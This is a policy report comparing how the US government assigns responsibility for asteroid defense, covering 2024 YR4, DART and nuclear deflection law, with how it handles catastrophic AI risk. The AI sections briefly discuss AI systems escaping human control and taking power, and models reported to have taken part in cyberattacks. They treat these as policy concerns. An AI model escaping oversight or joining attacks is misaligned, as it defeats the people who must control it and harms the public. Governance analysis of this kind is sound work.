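Radar could have settled the matter within days. The asteroid had passed Earth on Christmas Day, two days before its discovery, and was already moving away. NASA's Goldstone radar could have observed it only until about 29 December, before anyone knew it was important, and its three operators were away for the holidays. The Arecibo radar could have observed it until about 2 January if it had still been standing. Borzych reports Farnocchia's estimate that Arecibo alone would by then have determined the orbit as precisely as months of other observations eventually did. No agency had a duty to replace Arecibo after it collapsed, and its loss probably extended the uncertainty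 from a week to two months.

Astronomers who study what asteroids are made of also missed their best chance, because they don't routinely check the Sentry list. NASA has since tested automatic alerts for these astronomers.

The system also depended on very few people. On 8 January wildfires forced JPL to close, and its servers went down for the first time in decades. Farnocchia kept working from his home in Idaho, two colleagues in other states helped restore the systems, and the European teams continued their own calculations. The backup worked, but the review found that few people are trained to do this work. It also recommended more staff for the PDCO, since new telescopes could raise level 1 alerts to as many as one a month.

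NASA sent the formal notices much as the rules intended, although a new administration had taken office eight days earlier and the agency had to find out whom to contact. The notices went out on the evening after the three teams agreed on the figure. A day's delay is harmless when the possible impact is almost eight years away, but it would be far too long for an object like 2018 LA.

Communicating with the public was harder. NASA decided not to publish a map of places the asteroid might hit, because the map would have obscured the much larger chance that it would miss Earth. An amateur published a fairly accurate one anyway, and a newspaper then redrew it with several countries added. NASA's reasoning was sound, but anyone with the public data can draw such a map. An official version with the odds printed on it would probably have done less harm.

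### The chance of hitting the Moon

As the asteroid faded from view, the chance that it would hit the Moon rose to 4.3 percent. A lunar impact would not endanger people on Earth, but *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) examined how rock thrown off the Moon could reach Earth and damage satellites. Neither the PDCO nor IAWN has instructions to monitor lunar impacts, so no one was responsible for this risk.

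Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to observe the asteroid again. But de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues found two dates in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope could photograph it against enough stars to measure its position (*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, 2026). The asteroid was the faintest near-Earth object anyone had ever detected.

Their figures show how sharply one good set of observations can change the odds. Before February, the asteroid's predicted position in 2032 had an uncertainty of 23,000 kilometres (one standard deviation), and only a band 2,630 kilometres wide would lead to a lunar impact. The band lay about 0.43 standard deviations from the centre of the prediction, where the bell curve has a height of 0.364, so the chance was about:

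2,630 ÷ 23,000 × 0.364 = 4.2%

The new observations cut the uncertainty to 720 kilometres and put the predicted position about 28 standard deviations from the band, so the chance fell to zero. If the predicted position had been in the middle of the band, with the same uncertainty, the chance would have risen to about 93 percent.

The asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre. Webb's data also ruled out any impact on Earth for the next hundred years. EarthSky (2026) dates NASA's announcement to 5 March 2026.

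De Wit and colleagues expect more cases like this, because new telescopes will find many small asteroids that soon become too faint to follow from the ground. The Webb observations of 2024 YR4 used time that the telescope's director can award at short notice. Astronomers had also asked for a standing allocation for urgent targets, but the telescope's managers had refused, so anyone who needs Webb for an impact warning has to request time in each case.

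### What the exercises changed

NASA and FEMA have held a numbered series of five tabletop exercises, in 2013, 2014, 2016, 2022 and 2024, in which officials talk through an invented impact threat. Sources count them differently. The National Science and Technology Council reported four by January 2021, but NASA numbered the 2022 exercise as the fourth.

The early exercises mainly taught FEMA officials about asteroids and NASA's scientists how to explain the hazard to disaster managers. By 2021 the working group had also written a standard warning notice, which gives the chance and date of an impact, the places at risk, the likely damage, and whether a space mission could prevent the impact. NASA had also begun to check its contact list every year. It is hard to say how much of this came from the exercises, because the 2018 national strategy already required the same work.

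State and local officials took part in the 2022 exercise, in which astronomers discovered an asteroid about six months before it was due to hit North Carolina. The participants concluded that the United States could not launch a mission that quickly, which left evacuation as the main option. In the 2024 exercise, participants had fourteen years' warning of an asteroid with a 72 percent chance of impact, but it would be too close to the Sun to observe for seven months. They found that nobody had settled how governments would decide on a mission or keep funding one through many annual budgets, and that plans for managing the disaster on the ground were not well defined.

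The exercises were better at finding gaps than at closing them. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy and Action Plan for Near Earth Object Hazards* (2023) still listed adding asteroid impacts to general disaster plans as a task to be done. An evacuation would need such plans because, as the Secure World Foundation's *Leading on Global Planetary Defense Efforts* points out, regional, state and local governments would all have to take part and agree on their duties in advance.

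The clearest benefit of the exercises came in 2025, when the people who had to send the warnings already had a procedure and knew one another. Fast's message to NASA's leaders and FEMA included the sentence "This is not an exercise." Asteroid 2024 YR4 also showed that the exercises were unrealistic in one respect. Players usually began planning a deflection when an asteroid reached level 1 on the Torino Scale. In practice, that would mean planning several missions a year against asteroids that were going to miss.

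### The DART test

NASA has changed an asteroid's motion once, when its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos on 26 September 2022. Dimorphos is about 150 metres across and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. The spacecraft weighed about 580 kilograms and was travelling at about 6 kilometres per second relative to Dimorphos when it hit.

NASA chose a pair of asteroids because the result would be easy to measure. A collision changes an asteroid's speed by only millimetres per second, and such a change can take years to detect in an orbit around the Sun. But Dimorphos, the smaller asteroid, circled Didymos every 11 hours and 55 minutes, and telescopes on Earth could time its orbit from regular dips in the pair's brightness. The choice was also safe, because changing that orbit could not send either asteroid towards Earth.

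NASA had set a minimum of 73 seconds for success. The collision shortened the orbit by about 33 minutes.

The effect was large because of the debris. When a spacecraft digs a crater, rock flies backwards and pushes the asteroid forwards, much as exhaust pushes a rocket. Engineers describe this with a factor called beta, the momentum the asteroid gains divided by the momentum the spacecraft brings. If no debris escaped, beta would be 1. A team led by Andrew Cheng of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which built DART, estimated it at about 3.6, so the debris contributed more than twice as much momentum as the spacecraft. The true value could be from 2.2 to 4.9, because nobody had measured the mass of Dimorphos. ESA's Hera spacecraft, due to arrive in late 2026, should narrow that range.

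In 2025 a team led by Tony Farnham of the University of Maryland complicated the result when it tracked 104 boulders in pictures from a small Italian spacecraft that had followed DART. The boulders carried a good deal of momentum, mostly at right angles to DART's path. Debris can therefore push an asteroid sideways as well as forwards, which engineers would have to allow for when aiming.

DART showed that a spacecraft can find and hit a small asteroid on its own, and that the push can be larger than the simplest estimate. It did not show that the same spacecraft could save Earth from an asteroid of that size. The collision changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres per second. If Dimorphos had been travelling alone on a course for Earth, that change would have moved it about 2,500 kilometres in ten years, including the extra distance that builds up because a change in speed also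 changes how long each orbit takes. Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so in most cases the asteroid would still have hit.

A smaller asteroid is much easier to move. One 60 metres wide has about a sixteenth the mass of Dimorphos. With the same beta, the same collision would move it about 16,000 kilometres in four years, enough to turn a direct hit into a miss. But the collision might also break it apart, and DART did not test how an asteroid that small would behave.

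NASA also chose the test's target, knew its orbit well and had years to prepare. In an emergency, it might have to hit an asteroid whose size and structure were largely unknown.

### How soon a spacecraft could fly

No spacecraft is ready to inspect or deflect an asteroid. The National Science and Technology Council estimated that even a well-understood design would take at least three years to build and prepare for launch, not counting the flight. DART took a little over four years from NASA's approval in August 2018 to its collision. Deep Impact, which fired a 372-kilogram projectile into a comet in 2005, took about six years from selection to impact.

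After the scare over asteroid 2024 YR4, a NASA group led by Brent Barbee worked out what a mission to it would have required. In theory, a spacecraft could have left in December 2025 and arrived in February 2027, early enough to inform a decision about deflection. But Barbee told Borzych that such a fast mission was not possible with current technology. The council estimated that a spacecraft approved in spring 2025 would have been ready no earlier than spring 2028.

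The international criteria and the American benchmarks of 2021 set out when governments should act.

| Step | Chance of impact | Size or damage | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | over 1% | over 10 m | Any |
| Governments prepare on the ground | over 10% | over 20 m | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG plans possible missions | over 1% | over 50 m | Within 50 years |
| United States considers a visit to inspect the object | over 1% | over 50 m | Within 50 years, but long enough to fly the mission |
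| United States considers deflection | over 10% | About 100 or more American deaths that evacuation could not prevent, or American losses above the cost of the mission | Within 50 years |

By late January 2025, 2024 YR4 met the conditions for a warning, for mission planning and probably for an inspection. SMPAG met on 5 February and decided it was too early to recommend missions, preferring to wait until the asteroid faded from view in April or May, when the odds would be clearer. The decision was reasonable, because most such threats disappear, and this one did two weeks later. But if the chance of impact had settled at 10 percent in May, governments would have lost three months from a schedule already too tight for the mission Barbee's group described.

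The American benchmark for deflection has a different weakness, which is that it counts only American losses. The possible impact points for 2024 YR4 ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. Even with an impact probability of 10 percent or more, the asteroid would probably not have met the benchmark. For such cases, the council recommended only that the United States consult other countries.

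Keeping a spacecraft in storage, or at least a finished design and the parts that take longest to make, would save time. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) notes that the National Academies recommended a practice flyby of an asteroid 50 to 100 metres wide, a range that includes 2024 YR4. Japan's space agency has suggested keeping twelve small spacecraft in orbits that would allow one asteroid flyby a month. Nobody has funded either idea as a standing service.

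The asteroid Apophis will pass about 32,000 kilometres from Earth in April 2029, close enough to see with the naked eye, giving space agencies a chance to rehearse on a known date. Astronomers have ruled out an impact for at least a century. In 2019, NASA engineers studied a small spacecraft that could reach Apophis before the pass and would cost about $69 million. They assumed that work would start in January 2024 and take three years, but NASA did not build the spacecraft. Its plan to send the old OSIRIS-REx spacecraft instead has depended on yearly budget disputes. Europe is preparing its own mission.

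### Who could order a mission, and who would pay

In 2013 Holdren could not tell Congress who would lead a deflection. The 2021 working group recommended that the National Security Advisor coordinate the overall response and that NASA lead the planning and execution of any space mission. The Defense Department, FEMA and the State Department would keep much the same roles as in Holdren's 2010 letter, and the Energy Department would help assess the options.

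The agencies would then advise the President, who would make the decision. The working group said little about how the President would decide, because it treated the political, social and legal questions as outside its task. Its division of roles is only a recommendation, so a later administration could ignore it without breaking any law, and it doesn't require any agency to keep a mission ready.

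Building and launching the spacecraft would be more familiar work for NASA. It could use its own centers or a contractor, as it did for DART, and buy a commercial rocket.

Getting the money would be harder. The council put the cost of a deflection mission at $400 million to $800 million, which Congress would have to provide. That is roughly eight to twenty times what NASA expects to spend each year from 2028 on everything in planetary defense except NEO Surveyor. The council suggested funding a visit to inspect the asteroid with money from similar science missions, since the visit would have scientific value in any case. Congress could act quickly in an obvious emergency, but a 10 percent chance of an impact twenty years away would give legislators the dilemma the 2010 task force described.

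### Nuclear explosives and the law

A spacecraft like DART would be too weak to deflect a large asteroid or one found late. A nuclear explosion near the surface would heat a thin layer of rock until it flew off and pushed the asteroid the other way. A larger or closer explosion could break the asteroid up, but nobody has tried either method in space.

The nuclear weapons laboratories have the knowledge needed to prevent an impact. Scientists from Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos belong to a working group that NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office set up to model impacts and ways to prevent them. They simulate how an asteroid would respond to a collision or an explosion, and NASA uses the results to compare missions. The group met at Livermore in February 2020. NASA's 2017 directive did not include the Energy Department, which runs the laboratories, in its list of agencies to notify.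 In January 2025, NASA notified the department's nuclear security agency anyway, in a second round of messages.

The laboratories could supply the device, but only the President could authorize its use. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, however, forbids any nuclear explosion in space, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to place nuclear weapons in orbit or station them in space. Neither has an exception for asteroids. A country might argue that necessity excused a breach, or ask the UN Security Council for approval, which any permanent member could veto. The treaties would probably not stop a government facing certain catastrophe, but they make it much harder to test a nuclear deflection beforehand, so a government might have to attempt one with an untested method.

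Even without a nuclear device, a failed mission could create legal trouble. A country is liable for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, but it is unclear whether an asteroid it has pushed off course counts as one. If a partial deflection moved the point of impact from one country to another, the second country would certainly argue that it does. SMPAG gives governments a place to discuss such problems in advance.

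### Could the means of deflection be misused?

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued in *Nature* that the ability to deflect asteroids might be more dangerous than the asteroids. They reasoned that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can, in principle, push another towards it. Many more asteroids pass fairly close to Earth than will ever hit it, so a government that wanted a weapon would have many to choose from. Large impacts are also extremely rare, while reckless or murderous leaders have come to power several times in a century. They concluded that governments should search for asteroids but not develop powerful means of deflection until they found one that needed deflecting.

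One reply is that hitting Earth is much harder than missing it. Moving an asteroid a few thousand kilometres in almost any direction is enough to protect Earth. To use one as a weapon, a government would have to move it much further, perhaps a million kilometres, and steer it accurately. By the calculation above, DART's push would have moved Dimorphos a quarter of one percent of that distance in ten years. The plan would also take years, while nuclear missiles would reach their targets in half an hour, and other countries' telescopes could see the change in the asteroid's orbit.

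This argument is convincing for spacecraft that collide with an asteroid, but less so for nuclear explosives, which could push far harder. A patient government could also look for an asteroid that was about to pass close to Earth or another planet, whose gravity would magnify the effect of a small push. Secrecy would still be difficult, but a leader who expected to die anyway might not care.

Another reply is that waiting to build a spacecraft uses up warning time. Sagan and Ostro assumed that a search would give decades of warning, but the warning for 2024 YR4 was eight years, and building a spacecraft would have taken at least three of them. Their advice works much better for the largest asteroids. Astronomers have now found nearly all of these and ruled out impacts from them for the next century, so there is little reason to keep nuclear devices ready for them. Smaller asteroids are the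 more likely threat, and a spacecraft like DART, which is nearly useless as a weapon, could often deflect them if it launched early enough.

The risk of misuse is therefore a good argument against a standing nuclear system, but not against keeping a spacecraft like DART in storage. It is also a reason to make decisions openly, because other countries would find it easier to trust a mission if they had helped to plan it and could check the orbit themselves.

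### Which jobs have an owner

| Job | Responsible body | Owner in 2026? | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | NASA | Full | Unsteady money |
| Warning | NASA for governments, FEMA for the American public | Full for governments, partial for the public | Few staff, and little practice in alerting the public |
| Deflecting | NASA for research and tests | None for an actual mission | No binding assignment, no spacecraft and no money set aside |
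| Responding | FEMA, with state and local governments | Partial | General disaster plans that barely cover impacts |

NASA counts as a full owner of the job of finding asteroids because it has finally committed to the telescope that the 2005 goal required, although funding is still the weakest part of that ownership. Its ownership of warning is newer and rests on a directive instead of a law, but the response to asteroid 2024 YR4 showed that the duty was real, because people knew they had to act at a 1 percent chance of impact and did so.

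Since 2013, the technology for deflecting an asteroid has advanced more than any other part of deflection, and the assignment of responsibility for doing it has advanced least. A President could assign that responsibility by ordering NASA to maintain the ability to inspect and deflect a small asteroid within a set time. The order would not need a new law, but Congress would have to appropriate money for the spacecraft.

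## Who holds catastrophic risk from AI in government

NASA has had a legal duty to search for dangerous asteroids since 2005. As of December 2026, no federal agency has a comparable duty to find out how dangerous advanced AI systems are, and none has clear power to stop a company from releasing one. A small center in the Commerce Department tests systems that companies agree to share. A task force under the Director of National Intelligence is preparing a report for the President. The Department of Homeland Security must assess catastrophic risks of all kinds once every ten years.

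### One law for asteroids and AI

The ten-yearly assessment is the only one of these arrangements with its own act of Congress, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022. The act, which is in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its examples are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden changes to the climate, and threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies". The act does not name AI, but AI falls under emerging technologies.

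The act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate the assessment. They must consult officials from across the government, including the NASA Administrator and the Commerce official in charge of technology standards. The list of officials they must consult does not include the Director of National Intelligence, who now leads the President's AI task force.

Congress wanted the first report by December 2023 and another every ten years. Each must estimate the risk over the next 30 years and forecast whether it will rise or fall in the next ten. The department must also add to federal disaster plans a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe.

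A ten-year interval is reasonable for asteroids, because the rate of impacts does not change, but it is far too long for AI. The act also deals only with assessing catastrophes and caring for survivors, and gives the department no power over the companies that build AI systems.

### What RAND found

Homeland Security gave the assessment to a research center that RAND, a nonprofit research organization, runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the unclassified research on six hazards. For each, the report considered how a catastrophe might happen, how many people it might kill, and how it might damage ecosystems, economies, governments and "human capability", which includes health and control over one's surroundings. The report looked beyond deaths because a society could collapse even if most of its people survived.

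The team did not make probabilities the main result. AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so there is no record to calculate a rate from. The six hazards also arise in such different ways that the team thought ranking them by probability would hide more than it revealed. The team judged that the evidence supported reliable estimates only for supervolcanoes and for asteroids and comets.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
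|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | Every 100 years for objects of 30 m, 100,000 years for 300 m, 10 million years for 3 km | Geological record and observations | Constant or decreasing |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear for past eruptions, weaker for global effects | Constant |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects | Increasing |
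| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term | Increasing |
| Severe pandemic | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones | Increasing |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Very little | Increasing, with low confidence |

By these figures, a supervolcano eruption is more than six times as likely as the impact of a 300-metre asteroid. Yet Willis and colleagues found no organized international effort to monitor supervolcanoes. So a hazard's likelihood does not determine whether it gets an owner. Asteroids probably have one partly because telescopes and spacecraft can help protect against them, whereas nobody has a credible way to prevent an eruption.

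The assessment treats AI mainly as something that could make other catastrophes more likely. For example, a faulty system might falsely report a nuclear attack, and a leader might order retaliation. AI could help someone design a new pathogen or poison, although that person would still have to make it. Attackers could also corrupt the software that runs a power grid.

The team found "no compelling evidence" that AI systems could escape human control and take power within 30 years. This conclusion is weaker than it may seem, because the same report warns that low confidence does not mean low probability. The best available numbers came from surveys. In 2022, the median answer among 559 machine learning researchers was a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. Such surveys record researchers' beliefs, which nobody can check against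 past events.

The evidence has also changed since 2024, when the report described loss of control as a thought experiment. By late 2026, AI companies had disclosed that their own models had taken part in cyberattacks. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they give investigators real cases to study.

The assessment is weakest on what to do after an AI catastrophe. For asteroids, the team listed evacuation and other preparations on the ground. For AI, it called response and recovery "not applicable" because things could go wrong in too many ways. But most of the cases it described would end in familiar emergencies, such as a pandemic or a long power cut. FEMA and the health agencies can prepare for those without knowing whether AI will cause them.

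### What the government did next

The RAND team recommended more federal research, more international cooperation, and detailed plans where the evidence was good enough. In practice, this advice favours planning for asteroids and further study for AI.

The report also described President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a step in the right direction. The order required developers of powerful systems to share their safety test results with the government. It also required the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense and Energy to assess the dangers of AI in areas such as nuclear weapons and critical infrastructure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, within months of the report's publication.

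In the autumn of 2026 the White House asked for two more studies of AI risk, one from its new task force and one from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Further study may be useful, because AI has changed a great deal since 2024. But the 2022 act had already required an official assessment, and the government was again commissioning reports before deciding who should act on them.

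### The testing center at the Commerce Department

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The latest name is consistent with an executive order of 29 September requiring agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

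The center has no statute of its own. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish it in law and authorize funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Unless such a law passes, an administration can rename the center, change its work or close it without asking Congress. Even then, the center would need an appropriation each year.

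The US center for AI safety has a budget of $10 million a year, about a quarter of what NASA planned to spend on planetary defense in 2024, excluding its new telescope. The figure comes from *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report of November 2026 carried by La Nación, which describes an organization in poor condition. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run both the center and NIST. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

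The center relies on companies to voluntarily share details of the models it tests. The leading developers agreed to do so under Biden, but no law requires them to continue. They are also promoting private evaluators, whose access they can limit and whose contracts they can end. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, told the Associated Press that this left the purpose of government testing unclear.

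PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls the center an independent division of the Commerce Department, but says the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This claim comes from two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. If the claim is true, the arrangement could bring the center more attention and money, but it could also make it harder for staff to publish a finding that embarrassed the administration or a company it favoured. That concern is more serious because the center has been silent since the summer, so outsiders can't check whether anyone has altered its findings.

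### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, use an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", but by November his administration had not said how it would check what the companies did, according to an Associated Press report in La Nación.

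On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post. Its leaders are:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who is in charge
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce

*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Trump's post does not mention. The post also leaves out the heads of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the departments that would have to test AI systems or respond to a disaster.

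According to the post, quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the force's first task is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and it must also protect Americans' interests. It will review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks, breaches and other failures, and recommend improvements, including ones that need no new law. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on risks and opportunities and on what the government's role should be. It answers to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

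The force's legal basis is thin. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) describes the executive order of 29 September, five days before the announcement, which covers terminology. The White House said in November that Trump had formally established the force. But only Congress can create new powers over private companies, so a President can't give them to a task force. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration is not presenting the force as a conventional regulator.

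Its members do have powers in their own jobs. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can act against businesses that deceive the public, so it might be able to pursue a company that publicly promised outside audits and then did not have them. That would make the accord slightly stronger than it looks. But the FTC would still decide whether to act, and a case would probably begin only after the company had broken its promise.

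Clayton has said that the risk of not being first is high, and that falling behind would increase other risks, particularly from American adversaries. This is coherent, since a country with the most advanced systems may be better able to defend itself, but it gives the force two aims that can conflict. If a test suggested that a new American model was dangerous, the same officials would have to weigh delaying it against keeping the country's lead.

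### Energy, Homeland Security, intelligence and chips

Other parts of the government have powers over particular dangers. The Energy Department maintains nuclear weapons and protects the secrets of how to make them. Its nuclear security agency has worked with Anthropic to test whether AI models reveal such knowledge. Homeland Security helps protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, and FEMA would manage relief after any large disaster. The intelligence agencies can warn of AI programs in other countries, but most of the leading developers are American and so fall outside these agencies' usual targets.

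The Commerce Department has the most direct power over who can build advanced AI, because it can refuse to license exports of the necessary chips. It does not always refuse. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, though none had been shipped by then, according to licensing records cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). In November the department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centers abroad. These rules can slow foreign companies, but they don't prevent an American company from building a dangerous system at home.

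### Clearer duties in Europe and the states

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much clearer authority. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The office's main limitation is that it has much less power over a model that an American company uses only internally, because it controls access only to the European market.

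Britain's AI Security Institute is closer to CAISSI in its powers but much better funded. It is part of a government department, relies on developers' agreement to test their models, and can't block a release. The Associated Press puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of the institute's, which implies that the institute gets about $80 million a year. The institute shows that a government can build expertise in testing without a special law.

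Under California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents. Large developers must normally report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, who must report incidents within 72 hours.

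Both laws create real duties. But a million dollars is a small sum for companies of this size, and neither state can make another state or a foreign government act on a warning. Congress could also override them. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting a federal AI bill so that it would replace only weaker state laws.

### Who passes the four tests

The table applies the four tests of ownership to the main bodies.

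| Body | Duty | Authority | Resources | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Testing AI systems, by executive decision | Only over systems that companies share | $10 million a year, no permanent head | Weak since it stopped publishing |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinating and reporting, by presidential announcement | None of its own | None announced | To the President and his chief of staff |
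| Homeland Security and FEMA | Assessing catastrophic risk and planning relief, by law | Over federal disaster plans | General disaster staff and funds | To four congressional committees, every ten years |
| Energy Department | Nuclear security, by law | Over nuclear secrets, not AI models | National laboratories | To Congress, for nuclear security |
| Intelligence agencies | Warning of foreign threats, by law | To collect intelligence | Large | To Congress, mostly in private |
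| Commerce export controls | Limiting sales of sensitive technology, by law | Over chips sold abroad | Licensing staff and investigators | To Congress |
| EU AI Office | Enforcing rules for general-purpose models, by law | Can restrict models and seek fines | Commission staff | To EU institutions and courts |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing AI systems, by government policy | Only by agreement with companies | About $80 million a year | To ministers and Parliament |
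| California Office of Emergency Services | Receiving incident reports, by law | Attorney general can seek penalties | An existing state agency | To the state government, with public reports from 2027 |
| New York's AI office | Overseeing large developers, by law from 2027 | Backed by state penalties | New, with no record yet | To the state government |

No American body passes all four tests for catastrophic risk from AI. The EU AI Office comes closest, within the EU market.

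Dealing with catastrophic risk from AI involves four jobs, much like those in planetary defense: measuring how dangerous AI systems are, warning of danger, stopping a dangerous system, and responding to the damage. CAISI partly owns the job of measuring. It has the task and some expertise, but it can't compel a company to submit a model, and it no longer makes its findings public.

The testing methods are immature too. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. A tester might see that an agent booked the right flight and miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

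California has assigned responsibility for warning of dangerous AI incidents, and New York soon will, but the federal government has not. Federal agencies may learn of an incident from the company, a state or the news. The Super Intelligence Force's review of how agencies are notified could improve this. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants Congress to require companies to report incidents.

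Nobody in the federal government is clearly responsible for stopping a dangerous AI system. The same group has called for power to halt the deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk, which would be unnecessary if an agency clearly had that power. In an emergency, a President might try to use powers that Congress granted for other purposes, but the company could challenge this in court while the system kept running.

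FEMA is responsible for part of the response to an AI catastrophe, as it is for an asteroid impact. It can organize food and shelter after a long power failure, whatever the cause, but it is not equipped to shut down software that is still spreading. The RAND assessment did not provide it with a plan for such a case.

### Are the existing regulators enough?

The best argument that existing regulators are enough follows from RAND's main finding. If AI mostly makes familiar catastrophes more likely, the agencies that already deal with those catastrophes are the right ones to prevent them. The Energy Department knows which nuclear information is dangerous, and health agencies know which pathogens are. Willis and colleagues also argued that the weaknesses of the economy and the power grid determine whether AI turns a disruption of either into a catastrophe. The people who run and regulate those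 systems are better placed to fix the weaknesses than a new AI agency would be.

The case for caution is also practical. A regulator that had to approve every new model could slow useful work, including research on vaccines and defenses against cyberattacks, and its rules might be out of date within a year. The administration's approach lets officials find out what existing laws can do before they ask for new ones.

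The argument is more convincing for harm within one sector than for a general-purpose model, which could help with both a cyberattack and a biological weapon. Each agency would see only part of the danger, and none has a duty to examine the whole model before its release. No existing regulator deals with a system that escapes its developer's control unless it breaks into something the regulator oversees, such as a power station or a bank.

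The federal road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets standards that manufacturers must meet. CAISI can test a model only with the company's consent, and it can't publish the results or set binding standards. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues that putting intelligence and defense officials in charge creates a further danger because it encourages secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Some secrecy is justified, since a full report on how a model helps to make a weapon could be dangerous. But the government could publish whether a model passed a test without explaining how to misuse it.

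Existing regulators can handle many of the harms AI might cause, and a new agency should not take over their work. But some part of government still needs the authority to examine the most capable models, receive reports of serious incidents, and delay a release when the evidence of danger is strong enough. CAISI would be the natural place for the testing if Congress established it in statute and gave it a much larger budget. The power to delay a release could go to a different body, so that the scientists who run the tests are not also under pressure to approve the product.

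Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and many had promised closer oversight of AI companies. In the House, members of both parties have formed an AI safety caucus to help Congress respond when AI systems fail, but a caucus can't hold official hearings or issue subpoenas. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Without such a panel, several committees would each oversee part of the government's work on AI, and none would be responsible for all of it.

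## Which parts of the asteroid arrangement carry over to AI

Warning notices, exercises, audits and the other parts of the asteroid arrangement that gather information and pass it on carry over best to AI. The PDCO is a poor model for an AI office because it has no power over private companies, and an AI office would need some.

### Arguments for and against the comparison

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) imagines that astronomers find a large asteroid heading for Earth and that half of them give it at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. He argues that AI researchers had given much the same warning about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and had met with denial and mockery. His title refers to a 2021 film in which scientists' workable plan to stop an asteroid fails because of lobbyists and political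 convenience.

The analogy is weaker than it looks in two ways. Astronomers can settle disagreements about an asteroid by observing it, as they did with 2024 YR4 in two months. The scientists in the film also know what to do, whereas Tegmark writes that AI safety researchers have so far failed to develop a trustworthy plan. His 10 percent figure, from a 2022 survey, also depended on the wording of the question, since a similar question in that survey seems to have produced a median of only 5 percent.

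Tegmark compares people who oppose slowing AI to characters in the film who want to keep the asteroid because it is valuable, though he accepts that AI could bring enormous benefits if people can control it. Willis and colleagues, who assessed both hazards for Homeland Security, treat those benefits as a real difference between AI and asteroids. For AI they recommend considering net risk, the danger that remains after allowing for the benefits and any protective measures. Asteroids offer no benefits, so the only cost of deflecting one is the mission, whereas delaying an AI system may also delay a medicine.

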